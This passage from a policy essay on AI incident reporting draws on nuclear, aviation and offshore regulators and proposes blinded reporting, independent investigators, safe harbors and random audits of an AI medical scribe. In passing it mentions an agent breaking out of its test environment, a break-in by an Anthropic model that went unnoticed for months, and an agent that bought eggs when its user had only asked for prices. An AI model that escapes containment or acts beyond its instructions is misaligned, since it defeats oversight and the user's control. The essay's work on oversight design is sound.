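| US Atomic Energy Commission | Promoted civilian nuclear power | Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975 |
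| FAA | Promoted air travel | Congress removed the promotional mandate in 1996, after the ValuJet crash in Florida |
| US Minerals Management Service | Leased the seabed and collected oil revenue | The government split it into three bodies in 2010 and 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | A separate Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it in 2012, after Fukushima |

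Separating nuclear regulation from promotion in the United States did not immediately change how the regulator worked. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, much as operators at Three Mile Island did two years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the first event, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the NRC had kept some of its predecessor's promotional attitude. The NRC then set up an office to analyze reports from plants, which addressed the failure to turn reports into warnings better than the separation had.

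Concern for the industry again influenced the NRC in 2001, when it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant postpone an inspection for several weeks. Workers later found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the plant's owner money.

The FAA's change of mandate didn't prevent the failures in its oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. The House committee that investigated the crashes found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Flying became much safer in the decade after 1996, but airlines, manufacturers and the FAA also began a joint program to study accident risks around that time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new mandate.

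The offshore split separated rig inspection from revenue collection. But in 2016 Congress's auditors reported that restructuring the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

The best evidence that a split helped comes from Japan. The new authority found that the owner of the Tsuruga plant had rewritten geological records, and in 2024 it refused to let one of the plant's reactors restart, its first such refusal. But its rules were also much stricter than the old agency's, so independence may not be the only reason for the refusal. And in 2023 the authority approved a system that lets some reactors run for more than 60 years. One of its five commissioners voted against it, objecting that no new scientific finding had prompted the change.

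In all four cases, reformers also changed rules, budgets or staff, and there was no comparable unchanged regulator to measure the results against. Splitting an agency removes one reason to be lenient with an industry, but it doesn't give the regulator its own information or stop staff from hoping for jobs in the industry. The Gujarat reform did more, because it also changed who checked the results.

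### Blinded and mixed reporting for AI

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and AI vendors, recommended that hospitals voluntarily send confidential, "blinded" reports of AI safety events to independent organizations. A hospital could describe the dropped penicillin allergy without naming the patient, the physician or itself, and other hospitals using the same AI scribe could check their own notes.

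Hiding the hospital's identity reduces fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, but the report still has to come from the hospital. If the AI team decides what goes out, it can hold back an anonymous report as easily as one that names the hospital. Letting physicians and pharmacists report directly, as pilots do, would be better.

Reports should also keep the product's name and version. Until 1995, NASA removed the make and model of aircraft from its database, which must have made it hard to see whether one type had more trouble than another. The number of reports has grown since then, but this is weak evidence that people keep reporting when the product is named. Pilots don't sell the aircraft they report on, and AI vendors might object more strongly to having their products named.

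No single kind of reporter sees every incident. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from a Georgetown University research center, proposes combining mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports from individuals and reports from the public. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Wei and Heim give a more encouraging example from aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, through one main system and at least ten others. AI developers probably won't match that figure, because a wildlife collision is easy to recognize and doesn't embarrass anyone.

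Current proposals differ on whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, would require reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but would keep near-miss reporting voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). GovAI would make it mandatory. A voluntary system gets candid reports from people who want to help, but companies that prefer silence won't report. A mandatory system is hard to enforce because outsiders seldom learn of near misses.

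The law could require developers to report a short list of serious near misses, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, and let them report the rest voluntarily. Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked for prices. If an agency required a report for every incident this minor, it would have little time left for the serious ones.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that broad reporting requirements could burden developers and produce useless information, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that reporting would help a company prove in court that it had acted reasonably. She may be right about a company that fixed the problem, but a report also proves that the company knew about it.

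Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information privately with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how they use the agreement. In a 2026 brief on such channels, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, stresses getting actionable information promptly to the right people. Sharing between competitors could have prevented an accident like TWA's, but it doesn't help a hospital choose an AI scribe, and the companies selling the models decide what to share.

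### Independent investigators and the evidence they need

Finding the cause of a complicated failure takes more than a database. Both GovAI and CSET want independent investigations of serious AI incidents, and CSET proposes a permanent agency to conduct them. GovAI argues that the limited, voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face, produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. European rules don't require an outside investigation, nor do they require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

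The US National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious model for a board that investigates AI failures. It investigates aviation accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticize the regulator, the FAA, as well as the manufacturer. The board lets the manufacturer's engineers join the fact-finding because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but it excludes the manufacturer's lawyers, and it alone determines the probable cause. Courts can't admit the board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. An AI board could use the same arrangement to question a developer's engineers without letting them write the conclusion.

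Investigators also need records, which developers may delete. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI agent's failure can unfold over many steps, so a report needs details such as which tools the agent used and what it stored in memory. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by one of its models until August. By then, a developer that kept logs for only six months might have deleted the records of it.

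In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems have had to report serious incidents since August 2026, but the requirements for those systems, including the rules on logs, don't apply until December 2027 or later. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and improving ways to identify whose agent caused an incident. With better identification, OpenAI might have learned sooner about its role in the Hugging Face breach. Extra records also carry risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that incident reports can leak private data and that attackers may target the systems that collect them.

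### Whom a safe harbor should protect

GovAI suggests trial safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. The aviation rule helps show the limits of safe harbors. It protects individuals, and a company that earns money from a faulty product is in a different position from a pilot who misheard an instruction.

Similar treatment for companies can go wrong. In 2007, through an FAA program that normally spared airlines a fine, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown dozens of aircraft without required checks for cracks. It kept flying some of the planes for days before inspecting them, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and the airline later agreed to pay $7.5 million. The program got the violation reported, but it also let an official who was too friendly with the airline excuse it.

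IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a more balanced arrangement, in which developers would be protected from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system but penalized for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which approved auditors could help detect. This protection needn't excuse the harm itself. If the missing allergy injured a patient, the vendor's report could be inadmissible in court, but the patient could still sue using her medical record. A safe harbor that blocked her suit would deny victims compensation in order to get information for the regulator.

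Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fines deter the people whose information the system needs. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Aviation separates the two purposes fairly cleanly. NASA keeps reports of ordinary mistakes confidential, but it forwards reports of accidents to the safety board and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. A similar rule for AI could promise confidentiality for reports of near misses and send reports of deaths to an investigator.

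An outside body can keep people's names confidential and still publish a product's failure rate. It could report, for example, that a particular AI scribe omitted allergies in 3 of every 1,000 notes without revealing who signed them. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many notes the scribe wrote. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about public counts of AI incidents, which don't come with figures for how much the systems are used.

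California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report both collisions and miles driven. Few other AI systems have such figures. The public AI Incident Database, which relies on the media, had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average delay of 170 days. It had none for 57% of the months in that period.

### Random audits of AI outputs

Unlike every reporting system described so far, active surveillance doesn't depend on someone's decision to report. The FDA's Sentinel system, for example, searches insurers' and health systems' records for drug side effects. For the scribe, an outside auditor could take over the random comparison of drafts with recordings and check the results against what the hospital had reported.

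A chance of inspection also changes the AI team's incentives. In the earlier example, the team stayed silent when a hidden failure had a 10% chance of coming out, and reported once that chance reached 25%. Suppose an auditor independently checks 20% of visits, the same share as in Gujarat, and catches any failure in them. The chance of exposure becomes

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

and the team reports.

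Checking 20% of visits at a hospital with 50,000 visits a year means 10,000 comparisons, which would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. A much smaller sample is enough to measure the error rate. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%, and checking it would take 100 hours. A hospital with ten times as many visits would need a sample hardly any bigger.

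A regulator could therefore compare rates instead of trying to catch each hidden failure. If the hospital logged serious errors in 1% of drafts and the auditor found them in 5%, the hospital would have to explain the gap. Every unreported failure widens the gap, so the AI team couldn't count on the auditor missing a particular one. The hospital might have a good explanation, such as errors that physicians never noticed, so the first large gap should lead to better monitoring. A penalty would make more sense if the gap persisted.

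The regulator could also save money by auditing a random tenth of hospitals each year and returning to those with the largest gaps. The Gujarat team's related work gives a reason to be selective. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, extra inspections improved compliance, but officials had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. The random audits should continue, however, so that hospitals gain nothing by discouraging complaints.

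Software can extend an audit's coverage. CSET recommends exploring automated data collection. An AI model could compare every draft with its recording and flag suspicious cases for a physician. The physician should also read some drafts the model did not flag, to check for failures it missed. The audit's result depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so neither the vendor nor the AI team should choose that standard or the model.

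An auditor can check only what the hospital keeps, and the vendor may delete recordings after a few days. The hospital could ask patients for permission to keep a random sample of recordings for 90 days, under the auditor's control, and delete the rest as usual.
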